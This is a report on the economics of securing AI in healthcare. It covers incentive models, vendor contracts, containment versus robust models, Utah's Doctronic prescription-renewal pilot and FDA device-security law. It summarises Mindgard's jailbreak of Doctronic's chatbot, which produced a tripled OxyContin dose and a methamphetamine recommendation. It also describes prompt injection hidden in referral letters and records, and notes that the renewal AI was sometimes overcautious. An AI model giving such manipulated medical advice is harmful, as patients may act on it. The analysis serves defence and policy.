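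Suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4. Even though the product is already safer than that, the rule allows the developer to contribute nothing, because the specialist must then reach 0.4 by itself or leave the market. The developer loses a little revenue and saves all of its costs. The table shows this and other outcomes under the same equal split.

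| Minimum safety required | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 from the specialist | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.60 from the specialist | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 from the developer and 1.00 from the specialist | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, any specialist-only standard between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this shape, some weak standard will reduce safety however the two parties split the revenue, provided each gets a share. The range of harmful standards is wider when the developer gets more of the revenue. A specialist-only standard above 0.5 improves safety but can take away the specialist's whole profit.

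Standards that bind both the developer and the specialist double the safety level and leave both better off. A promise alone would not achieve this. If the developer voluntarily delivered 0.5, the specialist would add only its usual 0.25, for a total of 0.75. The specialist would then earn 0.313 and the developer 0.125, which is less than the developer earns with no agreement. The developer expects this, so it doesn't deliver 0.5 unless the law also binds the specialist.

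In a second version of the model, the two parties invest in performance as well as safety. Laufer and colleagues solved 49,686 cases with different standards and revenue splits. Weak rules on the specialist alone again backfired, and the best combinations of safety and performance came from rules on both parties. If work on safety makes work on performance cheaper, the regulated companies do more of both and exceed the minimum, but if the two conflict, companies spend less on performance.

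Nobody in this model pays for an accident. The companies care about safety only because it brings in revenue, and the model leaves out any harm to patients that does not affect sales.

### A model in which deployers overinvest

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, comes to different conclusions. This model has one developer and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. The order of moves is:

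1. The developer decides how much to invest in the safety of its model.
2. Each deployer negotiates the fee it will pay for access.
3. Each deployer decides how much to invest in making the model safer for its own use.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

Only the deployers face fines and damage to their reputations when accidents happen. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because deployers will pay more for a safer model.

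Investment here means collecting data for safety training. Each additional example costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the one before, along a curve that has the same form as one of Gordon and Loeb's. A deployer's best choice is to collect

k = max(0, T − n^ρ)

where n is the amount of safety data the developer used and T is the deployer's target. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the developer's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own. Deployers therefore free ride to some extent: when the developer does more, they do less. But they never cut back so far that total safety falls.

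The target is higher than the one that would maximise the profits of the whole industry. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts these customers as a gain, but for the industry they are mostly a transfer. Every agency does the same, so much of the gain cancels out. A deployer's own return on lower costs exceeds the industry's by a factor of

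(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

where m is the number of deployers and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five deployers and γ = 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If the cost of accidents is inversely proportional to the amount of data, the deployers' target is then almost twice the level that would be best for the industry.

Tsoy's model counts against the claim that deployers are the ones who underinvest. In the model, the developer is more likely to underinvest, because it pays for all of its investment but recovers only part of the benefit in fees. Suppose deployers pay a flat subscription, the developer has enough bargaining power to get half of the surplus, and ρ is 0.5. While deployers are still adding their own data, the developer collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The final products are no less safe,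 because the deployers make up the difference, but each deployer pays separately for work that the developer could have done once for all of them.

But industry profit is a poor benchmark for a hospital because it ignores everyone except the companies. Tsoy also uses a broader benchmark, market welfare, which adds customers' gains from buying the product but not the harm they suffer in accidents. By that measure, deployers overinvest only if competition is intense. Their target is about 9% too high in the example with five deployers, and about 18% too low for a deployer with no close competitor. Many rural hospitals are in roughly that last position, and few patients anywhere choose a hospital based on its chatbot.

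Neither benchmark counts all the harm to outsiders, such as patients. An appendix to Tsoy's paper shows how to add the harm to customers that companies do not pay for. In the five-deployer example, overinvestment turns into underinvestment once the preventable part of this harm exceeds about 22% of the deployers' own preventable accident costs. When ransomware hits a hospital, patients seem to lose about as much as the hospital does. If attacks on AI split losses the same way, the deployers' target would be about 20% too low.

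That calculation assumes that enough safety training could eventually prevent all harm to customers. If much of the harm is unavoidable, counting that harm can lower the best level of investment in training. Making the product safer also makes it cheaper to supply, so people use it more and suffer more of the accidents that training cannot prevent.

### Why the models disagree

Tsoy's model does not produce the backfiring effect. A standard for deployers that is below their target changes nothing, and one above it makes the products safer without causing the developer to do less.

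Much of the disagreement comes from how the last party responds to a less safe model. In Laufer and colleagues' game without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to safety however safe the model it receives is. If the developer does 0.1 less, the product is 0.1 less safe and the developer loses revenue. A minimum standard removes this penalty because the specialist has to make up any shortfall below the minimum. Tsoy's deployers have a safety target and make up shortfalls even without a rule, so a weak rule gives the developer no new opportunity to do less.

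These responses follow from the cost assumptions. Laufer and colleagues assume that each improvement costs more than the last but earns the same revenue, so the best amount to add is fixed. Tsoy assumes that each training example costs the same but is less useful than the last, so the best total is fixed.

The developer's incentive to leave work to others also depends on when the parties agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they agree on a revenue split before the developer does any work, so the developer can push costs onto the specialist without losing its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, so a developer that leaves more work to its customers gets a lower fee.

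Tsoy attributes the backfiring effect to the quadratic costs and to not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Competition probably matters least of the three, because Tsoy's formulas give a deployer a target even when it has almost no rivals.

A hospital usually sees a model's price after the developer has finished the model, as Tsoy assumes. But Tsoy also assumes that deployers know how safe the model is. Few deployers have tested their systems against attack, and a hospital that hasn't cannot add just enough protection to bring its assistant up to a target level of safety, or demand a discount for a weak one. A hospital that buys the same filter whatever the model's quality behaves more like the specialist in the other paper.

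Even so, a developer that sells to banks, schools and hospitals is unlikely to weaken its model because of a lenient rule for hospitals. Such a rule seems more likely to backfire when a vendor sells only to hospitals. If the law required hospitals to have a basic filter, that vendor might stop including a better one in its product.

Neither model includes an attacker who adapts to the defences or a chain of three companies. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller failures that more training data can steadily reduce. Jailbreaks may not fit that description very well.

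### What the contracts say

Developers' published terms resemble Tsoy's assumption that deployers bear the cost of accidents. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through the customer's application. If a visitor jailbreaks a hospital's chatbot, the hospital is responsible under these terms if it built the chatbot itself. If it bought a finished product that runs on the vendor's account, the vendor is responsible. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make its usage policies part of the contract, so a visitor who gets the chatbot to produce material those policies forbid could also cause a dispute between the customer and OpenAI.

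The terms relevant to prompt injection are those on actions. OpenAI's *Plugin Terms* cover outside applications to which its services can send requests, and OpenAI disclaims responsibility for what those requests contain. If a line hidden in a referral letter causes the model to send a hospital's booking system a request to cancel an appointment, the disclaimer appears to leave responsibility with whoever connected the booking system.

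Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for all their inputs and all the actions Claude takes. This could matter to a doctor who uses a personal account at work without the hospital's approval. The terms make no exception for actions caused by someone else's hidden instructions, although a court might.

Developers promise to cover some of their customers' losses through indemnities, which mainly concern intellectual property. ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic*, from an archive that tracks companies' terms, explains that Anthropic will defend business customers against intellectual property lawsuits and pay the costs if the customers have followed its terms. OpenAI's indemnity, as ConductAtlas quotes it, covers claims that a customer's use of the model's output infringes somebody's rights. A hospital could use these indemnities if a chatbot copied a publisher's diet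 sheet, but they would not help if a prompt injection led to a wrong dose and the patient sued.

Even the copyright protection has gaps. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI's does not apply if the customer has disabled safety features or if the claim arises from combining the output with another company's product. Healthcare vendors' products usually involve such a combination. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* describes similar exceptions in an earlier version of Anthropic's terms, which also excluded uses that broke Anthropic's rules.

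A contract can also require the customer to compensate the vendor. According to ConductAtlas's summary, OpenAI's business terms, revised in May 2026, make customers financially liable for other people's claims arising from their use of the service or their breach of the agreement. If somebody sued OpenAI over what a jailbroken hospital chatbot had told them, OpenAI might be able to recover the money from its customer, if local law allowed it to enforce the clause.

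Features still in testing come with less contractual protection. OpenAI's *Service Terms* offer them "as-is", with no indemnity and no warranty that content will be secure. A hospital that wants the newest agent features may have to accept these terms when people know least about how those features can be attacked.

None of these clauses guarantees that a model will resist attack to any particular degree. A developer could not reasonably promise full robustness, but it could, for example, commit to telling customers about serious jailbreaks and fixing them within a set time.

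Hospitals and vendors seldom publish their contracts with each other, so it is less clear which of them is liable. A vendor that has accepted responsibility for everyone who uses its application has good reason to pass it on to the hospital. A large hospital group may be able to refuse, but a small rural hospital probably has to accept the vendor's standard contract. It may then be liable for weaknesses in a model whose developer it has never dealt with.

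In Tsoy's model, how the developer and the deployers divide a given liability does not affect security. If the developer pays for more of the accidents, it raises its fees to match and everyone invests as much as before. This result holds because the two sides negotiate the fee and the deployer's safety investment together, with full knowledge of the risks, whereas a hospital that accepts standard terms negotiates neither.

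The division of losses therefore probably does matter in practice. In Varian's total effort case, the loss should fall on the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply. For a general jailbreak this is usually the developer, and for an assistant with unnecessary access to the booking system it is the hospital. The published terms put most of the responsibility on the account holder in both cases. That gives a hospital or vendor a reason to limit the assistant's access, but the developer has less reason to fix a weakness that mainly hurts its customers' patients.

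Some developers nevertheless spend heavily on safeguards, so they must have reasons beyond these contracts, such as their reputations and the threat of regulation. Their strongest defences are against requests for help with weapons, where the public would blame the developer for a failure. If a hospital's chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, the hospital would probably get much of the blame.

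## Whether limits on a system can replace a robust model

A hospital usually cannot make a developer strengthen its model, but it can limit what the model can do if someone fools it. If the hospital's assistant can only do harmless things, it may not matter much how easily people can manipulate it. The hospital could then sensibly spend almost nothing on the model's robustness.

### The argument for containment

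The case for relying on limits outside the model has four premises:

1. Nobody can make a model fully robust.
2. A model's output does harm only if it leads to an action.
3. The deployer can limit those actions from outside the model.
4. Such limits cost less than a more robust model.

The first premise is well supported, but it doesn't settle whether a hospital should pay for a more robust model. Such a model can be worth the price without being perfect, depending on the limits already placed on the system.

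Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to manipulate a hospital's AI assistant, 2% of the attempts fool the model, and each success costs $50,000. The expected loss is $1 million a year, and halving the model's failure rate would save $500,000. If the hospital first adds limits that block 95% of the harmful actions, the expected loss falls to $50,000, and halving the failure rate saves only $25,000. The numbers are invented, but good limits reduce the value of making the model more robust whenever they don't fail on the same attacks as the model.

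Conversely, a very robust model reduces the value of limits. Which of them a hospital should buy first therefore depends on the fourth premise, about cost. That comparison has to include the work that the assistant can no longer do under a limit. A rule that a nurse must approve every message, for example, is easy to write but takes up a lot of nurses' time.

In a hospital, the second premise is the most likely to be false, because people there act on what they read. Whether the third is true depends on the job, because some jobs need many more kinds of action than others.

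### The 2023 case against robust machine learning

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) makes the fullest argument that most companies should leave their models as they are. It is about classifiers, such as fraud detectors and spam filters.

They compare an ordinary model with a robust one that is slightly less accurate. A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p is the share of all inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and a successful attack costs c_a. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. The expected costs per input are then

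Ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

Robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

If ordinary mistakes and errors caused by attacks are equally harmful, the robust model is better only if the accuracy it gives up is less than the standard model's accuracy multiplied by the share of inputs that are attacks. If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate. A company that gives up two points of accuracy to stop these attacks loses more from additional ordinary mistakes than it saves.

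The cost of training further weakens the case for a robust model. Raff and colleagues estimate that the extra computation is 100 to over 1,000 times the ordinary amount. If this adds D to the cost of each prediction, the robust model saves money only if an error costs more than D/(pA − z). If z is larger than pA, the robust model loses money however much an error costs.

The assumption that both errors cost the same matters a great deal. Without it, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is

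z = c_a pA / (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p)

If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the company in the example should accept a loss of up to 8.7 points instead of 0.95. If attacks are also a hundred times rarer, it should accept a loss of less than a tenth of a point. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A bank, for instance, can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but not if a fraudster has already moved the money abroad.

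Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures that make attacks rarer or less useful. A company can require users to register, add rules written by people, retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working, and have staff check a random sample of its decisions. They apply these ideas to eight published cases. In one, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. A more robust face model might have helped, but they would have preferred to make people register in person and receive a cryptographic key.

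They found few cases where limits on the system could not replace a robust model. The clearest was an antivirus product that ran on customers' own computers, where anyone could study it and work out which text would make a malicious file look safe. Attackers can study a downloadable language model in the same way.

Raff and colleagues did not think hospitals needed robust models yet, because attacking a hospital's model took a lot of effort for little reward and ransomware paid better. They made exceptions for banks, governments and companies whose models other companies build on. A public hospital arguably falls under the exception for governments. They expected this to change, because as ordinary security improves, manipulating the model eventually becomes the easiest way in.

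### What language models have changed

The economics look different for a hospital that buys a language model, because it does not pay to train the model and the developer can spread the cost of robustness over all its customers. The hospital may not have to give up accuracy either. In FAR.AI's test of four leading models, the two whose safeguards held were also among the most capable on the market. When the better product is also more robust, the hospital saves nothing by choosing a less robust one, although a tendency to wrongly refuse legitimate requests remains a drawback.

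Attacks have also become easier. In the realistic tests that Raff and colleagues cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge of an image classifier succeeded at most a third of the time. Those attackers needed some technical skill to try, whereas anyone who can write a persuasive paragraph can try to jailbreak a language model.

Some of the cheap measures no longer cover every attacker. Requiring users to register discourages them from misbehaving, but it has no effect on an attacker who hides an instruction in a referral letter and never opens the hospital's software. Human-written rules work well when a model can only answer "approve" or "reject", but less well on a page of free text, which can be wrong in many ways.

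But the exception for suppliers has become more important now that so many products run on a few developers' models. So even if Raff and colleagues are right, somebody should pay for robustness, though perhaps not the hospital.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

A pilot in Utah is a good test of the argument because its defenders rely almost entirely on limits outside the model. In January 2026, the telehealth company Doctronic launched an AI chatbot that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions, under an agreement that temporarily relaxed some state rules. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* describes how it works. The patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their medicines and health. The system looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, then either renews it or passes the case to one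 of Doctronic's doctors.

That same month, Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security testing, attacked Doctronic's public chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that the chatbot tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and repeated false claims about vaccines. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, said such systems were among the easiest targets of his career.

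Doctronic's support desk handled a report about dangerous medical advice like a routine customer request. Mindgard sent the report on 23 January, and two days later an automated message said the issue was resolved. On 27 January, Mindgard wrote again to say that the flaws were still there and that it planned to publish. Two days after that, Doctronic's support system closed the ticket a second time. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, later told Axios that the company welcomed responsible disclosure and tested its own systems continually.

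Doctronic's main reply was that Mindgard had attacked the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, Pavelle says that the renewal system takes medicines from the patient's records, renews only what a doctor has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside clinical databases. It covers only about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances such as OxyContin. A researcher might persuade the chatbot to announce a new dose, but the chatbot could not change the code that issues prescriptions. Pavelle also points out that Mindgard had altered the chatbot's answers only in its own session.

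Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, responded that the company could not prove or disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed. Despite having something to sell, both companies agree on the central technical point that people can talk language models of this kind into producing unsafe text, but they disagree about whether this matters.

If Pavelle's description is accurate, the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks doesn't matter for OxyContin, because ordinary code enforces a drug list that blocks opioids even when someone has completely fooled the model. Containment works best in cases like this, and making the model much harder to jailbreak would add almost no protection.

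### What the drug list cannot block

Renewing a drug on the list can still be dangerous, because the patient may no longer be safe taking it. The list has included blood thinners, which can seriously harm someone who has developed a stomach ulcer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the pharmacy database records filled prescriptions. It does not reliably include recent blood tests or hospital notes, so a prescription can look active after a doctor has stopped the drug. In those cases, the system depends on the patient's answers and how the AI interprets them.

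A patient could also mislead a human doctor, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many medicines, typically for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. Manipulating an AI is therefore a needlessly complicated way to get more blood pressure tablets. An attacker gains little that they could not get elsewhere, which is probably the best reason not to spend heavily on the model's robustness in this case. The memorandum doesn't treat the comparison as a complete defence, because a pharmacist talks to the customer and may remember them, and because missing information matters most in chronic illness.

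A fixed list of drugs that a chatbot may renew protects patients only from the drugs that its designers thought to leave out. Pavelle fairly doubted that there was much of a black market for statins, but the list also included butalbital, a barbiturate that treats headaches and can cause dependence. The state has since removed it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives no reason for the removal, but a patient might well try to trick a chatbot into renewing a drug like that.

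The other safety evidence is about accuracy. Before the launch, Doctronic gave regulators figures showing that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) objects that agreeing with doctors in a structured test is not the same as resisting manipulation, and calls the separate live system reassuring but not conclusive. That seems right. Mindgard never attacked the renewal system and Pavelle only described it, so neither source can show whether the limits hold.

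The state reviewed Mindgard's findings. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, concludes that the safeguards greatly reduce the likelihood of harm to "typical users". It also confirms that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances, which is the more useful finding because typical users don't attack the system.

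The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also deals mostly with older threats. Its cybersecurity clause lists four specific protections: separate testing and live environments, enough server capacity, management of equipment through its life, and checks that nobody has altered the software. A hospital could have had all four in 2010, and none of them would detect a jailbreak.

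### What has happened since

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It was concerned about patients staying on outdated treatment without seeing a doctor, and complained that nobody had consulted it. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the pilot was already safe because, in its first phase, a doctor reviewed every renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

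The state later tightened the limits. It removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, as the May memorandum had proposed. The memorandum also proposed that patients on three anti-clotting drugs answer questions about bleeding before each refill, with any worrying answer going to a doctor. It also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms that disclaimed liability for malpractice. That clause could have left patients to bear the cost if the limits failed.

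Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the disputed recommendations, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate. When the AI did not recommend renewal, the doctors thought it had been too cautious 31% of the time. If that holds for every such case, about 9% of all requests went to a doctor unnecessarily, which is one drawback of the limits.

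These figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. The doctors also judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered, and human approval is a separate defence only if the reviewer has another source of information. If a patient had manipulated the AI into leaving out a symptom, the doctor might reasonably have approved the renewal.

Human review is also meant to shrink. In the second phase, the AI can send renewals straight to the pharmacy, and later, doctors check only a random sample. At first, Doctronic could apply to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 in each group of medicines, which is an improvement. But renewals for honest patients don't show how the system would respond to someone trying to fool it, so the pilot could pass every benchmark and lose its strongest limit without anyone having tried.

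Random checks work much better against repeated attacks than against a single one. If doctors review a random 10% of renewals, one fraudulent renewal has a 90% chance of escaping review. Someone who obtains 20 has only a 12% chance of never being caught, assuming that a doctor who reviewed one would recognise the fraud.

One of the state's safety improvements could give attackers a new way to manipulate the AI. The memorandum recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to let it retrieve their full medical records, so that the AI can see recent test results and hospital notes. This should make its decisions more accurate, but it would also expose the AI to documents written by other people, which could contain prompt injections. The drug list would still block an opioid, but a false line in a record could make an unsafe renewal look safe.

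The initial agreement set the pilot to run until October 2026 and let the state decide whether to extend it. Utah also approved similar pilots with other companies, including one in which an AI from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and starts treatment. It can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and must turn away or escalate patients who are pregnant or under 18. The worst direct result of fooling it is probably an unsuitable cream. Utah says independent firms stress-test the safeguards in these newer pilots, but doesn't mention such testing for the renewal pilots.

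### When the text itself does harm

Pavelle defended the renewal system by arguing that unsafe text does not authorise a prescription. This argument is weaker for the public chatbot, whose product is text. A patient who reads that tripling a dose is safe may take three tablets, which a drug list cannot prevent.

An ordinary jailbreak is still unlikely to harm a patient in this way, because the person reading the bad advice is the one who worked to produce it. Mindgard's researchers, for example, knew not to trust the advice they had manipulated the chatbot into giving. Prompt injection is riskier because the next patient to use a hospital's chatbot could get altered advice with no sign that anything was wrong.

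A hospital can partly limit the harm a model's text can do by having the model choose among answers its pharmacists have written. The worst an attacker can then do is make the model show the wrong one. This works for common questions, such as whether to take a tablet with food, but the hospital loses much of what it wanted from a language model, the ability to answer questions nobody anticipated.

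A note that a clinician reads is an intermediate case. The clinician can question it and knows enough to notice a wildly wrong dose, but is less likely to notice that a summary has left out an allergy, because nothing on the page looks odd. A link from each statement to the original document helps the clinician catch false statements but not omissions. Finding omissions requires reading the whole record, which is the work the hospital bought the assistant to avoid.

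A small amount of harm from text changes the earlier calculation. Suppose that $100,000 of the hospital's $1 million expected loss comes from people acting on what they read, and that limits block 95% of the rest. That leaves a loss of $145,000, more than two thirds of it from text. Halving the model's failure rate now saves about $73,000, almost three times as much as when all the harm came from actions that the hospital could block.

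### A cheap defence inside the application

A deployer that cannot change the model can still change the instructions it sends with each request. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study, led by the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, that measured how much this helps. The researchers gave 20 downloadable language models clinical cases that came with an unsafe instruction, and each model had to choose among safe and potentially harmful actions. In some runs, the researchers added a short reminder to verify a request or refer it to somebody else if it conflicted with safety.

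The models chose a potentially harmful action 16.6% of the time without the reminder and 10.1% with it, a relative reduction of 39%. The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models. The researchers used 601 cases, 501 of them synthetic variants of 50 templates and 100 from a database of real hospital records. They collected over 10 million outputs by varying the wording and repeating the runs, but all of these came from the same 601 cases.

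Adding a sentence or two of instructions costs almost nothing, so a hospital should probably do it even if it helps much less in practice. In the Gordon-Loeb model, this would be the first dollar spent on security, and the most productive. But one choice in ten was still potentially harmful, and no hospital would accept that from a system that acted on its own.

The study also tested only obedience, since nobody read the reminder and then rewrote the unsafe instruction to get around it, as an attacker could. The model receives the reminder and the attack through the same channel, so it may follow either. A fixed drug list avoids this weakness because an attacker's arguments cannot change it.

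The models were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated a case ten times under the same conditions, all ten answers fell into the same category in only 80.4% of the groups. In some of the other groups, the answers switched between safe and potentially harmful choices. A hospital that tries a dangerous request once and gets a safe answer may therefore get a harmful one the next time.

Doctronic uses a more elaborate version of the same idea, in which a second AI layer monitors conversations for risky behaviour and can intervene. This is harder to bypass than a reminder because an attacker has to get past two systems, but the second layer adds less protection if both fail on the same inputs.

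### Agents with wide access

Containment is hardest when the deployer wants the AI to do many different things. Suppose a hospital gives an agent access to every patient's record and lets it email records to other clinics. A rule that allows these emails will also allow the agent to send a record to a criminal, because only the address differs.

The hospital can let the agent send messages only to known addresses, a limit that would also have prevented the Ontario meeting assistant from emailing former staff. It can also let the agent open only the record of the patient whose letter it is processing. A hidden instruction in that letter could then expose one patient's record instead of, say, 200,000. These limits are cheap and greatly reduce the damage, but they don't prevent the attack. They also rule out some useful work, such as searching all the records for patients who have missed a scan.

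Human approval takes more staff time. If the agent writes 400 messages a day and somebody spends 30 seconds on each, checking them takes three hours and 20 minutes. At that rate, the hospital might keep most of the benefit, but the checker will probably start to approve messages without reading them. The hospital could require approval only for rare or irreversible actions, such as cancelling an operation or sending a record to a new address, and let the agent do the rest alone. It would then still depend on the model for a large number of small actions that nobody has checked.

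### When containment is enough

Limits on a system can fully replace a robust model when three conditions hold. First, the deployer must be willing to tolerate every action the system can take, even if an attacker chooses among them. Second, the limits must work without relying on the model's own account of the situation. A rule that blocks prescriptions for pregnant patients fails if the system learns about pregnancy only from a conversation the patient controls. Third, people must not act on the system's text in dangerous ways, which rules out a chatbot that discusses drug doses but not one that answers questions about parking.

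| System | Worst likely result of a successful attack | How far containment replaces robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that discusses parking and visiting hours | Embarrassing text | Almost fully |
| Acne treatment limited to low-risk creams | An unsuitable cream | Almost fully |
| Renewals from a fixed drug list | Renewal of a drug the patient should have stopped | Fully for drugs off the list, partly for the rest |
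| Summaries that a consultant reads | A missing allergy | Partly, if the consultant checks the record |
| Agent with access to one record and known addresses | A privacy breach for one patient | Partly |
| Agent with access to all records and any address | Theft of the whole database | Hardly at all |
| Free-text medical advice for patients | A dangerous dose | Hardly at all |

An organisation can reasonably spend very little on robustness if the limits on its system would keep a successful attack from doing much harm. A hospital whose system lacks such limits has to choose a more robust model, narrow what the system does, or accept the risk on its patients' behalf.

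A system can also move down the table after the hospital has set its budget. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its list for safety, but Pavelle hopes to add some once the system has proved reliable. Each addition may be reasonable, and diabetic patients could benefit. But a company that relies on a short list to make up for a weak model needs to retest the model against people trying to fool it before adding to the list.

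## What medical device security law has changed

Doctronic needed Utah's agreement before it could launch its renewal system, so the state could demand limits in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar power over makers of medical devices. Since 2023 it has been able to reject a new connected device if the manufacturer has not dealt properly with security. If this power has made devices harder to attack, a similar law might work for the AI products that hospitals buy.

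### Mandates, guidance, reports and penalties

A regulator that wants a maker of infusion pumps to spend more on security has several options. It can publish guidance on good practice, but the maker may meet the law in some other way. It can require the maker to report attacks, which informs hospitals but doesn't oblige anyone to prevent the next attack. It can fine the maker after a patient is harmed. Or it can bar the maker from selling the pump until the regulator accepts the pump's security.

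Guidance can work much like a mandate. Jung and Son (2026), in *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, compared the rules in South Korea, the US and the European Union. They found that guidance was formally optional in all three, but that manufacturers had to follow it to get their devices authorised.

Reporting rules differ more. South Korea requires manufacturers to report electronic intrusions to the regulator, healthcare providers and users. The US has no such rule, so manufacturers have to report a cyberattack only if it falls under the general rules on patient harm or on correcting and removing products. The US therefore collects little information after devices pass its strict pre-sale test, which makes it hard to tell whether the test works.

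### From guidance to section 524B

The FDA issued its first final guidance on security in device submissions in October 2014 and added guidance on devices already in use in 2016. According to PubKGroup, the health department's inspector general found that FDA reviewers in those years looked for security documents and often asked for more. But security wasn't on the checklist they used to decide whether a submission was complete enough to review, and their review template didn't prompt them with security questions.

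In December 2022, Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section took effect on 29 March 2023 and was due to join the "refuse to accept" checklist on 1 October (Won and Shapiro, 2023, *It's the Law Now*). From then on, the FDA could refuse to start reviewing a submission that did not meet the section's requirements, according to JD Supra.

In September 2023, the FDA replaced its 2014 guidance with a new version (FDA, 2023). It then drafted a chapter on the new law in its *Select Updates for the Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance* (2024) and issued a full revision in June 2025. The current version, FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), came out in February and changed little of substance. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) describes it as mainly an update to match a new quality regulation, which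 adopts an international standard.

### What a manufacturer must submit

Section 524B applies to any "cyber device", meaning a medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets the internet condition broadly, so a USB port is enough, even if technicians use it only briefly for servicing.

The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* requires manufacturers to set out a plan for looking for flaws after a device is sold, fixing them in a reasonable time and coordinating their disclosure, for example when an outside researcher reports one.

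The manufacturer must also have processes for designing and maintaining the device that give "reasonable assurance" of its security. It must provide patches for known unacceptable flaws on a justified regular schedule, and for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible.

Finally, the manufacturer must provide a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including those from other companies. Many devices share components, so one flaw can affect products from many manufacturers. A hospital with these lists can look up which of its devices contain the faulty component.

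The guidance describes the evidence that reviewers expect, such as a penetration test, in which skilled testers try to break into the device. The test report should state the testers' expertise, how independent they were from the device's designers and how long they spent testing. Riskier devices need more evidence. A thermometer that connects to nothing needs little, but one that helps control another machine needs much more.

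The law does not set a fixed level of security that devices must meet. Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) warns manufacturers that matching the security of an older device may not be enough if the threats have changed. In an FDA example, software that runs alarms at a nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. The agency would ask for more data and would probably reject the product if the data were inadequate. A standard that rises with the threat should make it harder for companies to get by with the same minimum every year, but it also leaves them less sure how much security is enough.

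### Why refusal is a stronger threat than a fine

Suppose good security would add $2 million to the cost of developing an infusion pump that will earn its maker $1.5 million a month. If the maker leaves the security out, there is a 5% chance that an attack harms a patient, investigators trace the harm to the pump and a regulator imposes a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $500,000, so the maker can expect to save money by leaving the security out.

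Now suppose the FDA can refuse the submission, and that fixing the design would take four months. After a refusal, the maker would lose $6 million in profit and still have to spend the $2 million. That $8 million total is less than the fine, but the loss is much more likely, because the FDA screens every submission, while a fine requires an attack, an investigation and proof. Even if reviewers noticed the problem only half the time, leaving out security would cost $4 million on average.

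These numbers are invented, and a delay may postpone some sales without losing them. But refusal also works on a start-up that could never pay a $10 million fine and has only one product to sell.

The FDA's position is weaker after a device goes on sale. A manufacturer that fails to maintain its security processes or provide the required patches commits a prohibited act, but the agency has to discover the failure and act on it. The same limitation would be serious for AI, because people keep finding new jailbreaks after a model's release.

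### Changes in paperwork and changes in security

No published study appears to isolate the effect of section 524B on how often attacks succeed or how many flaws devices contain. Most of the evidence is about manufacturers' submissions to the FDA.

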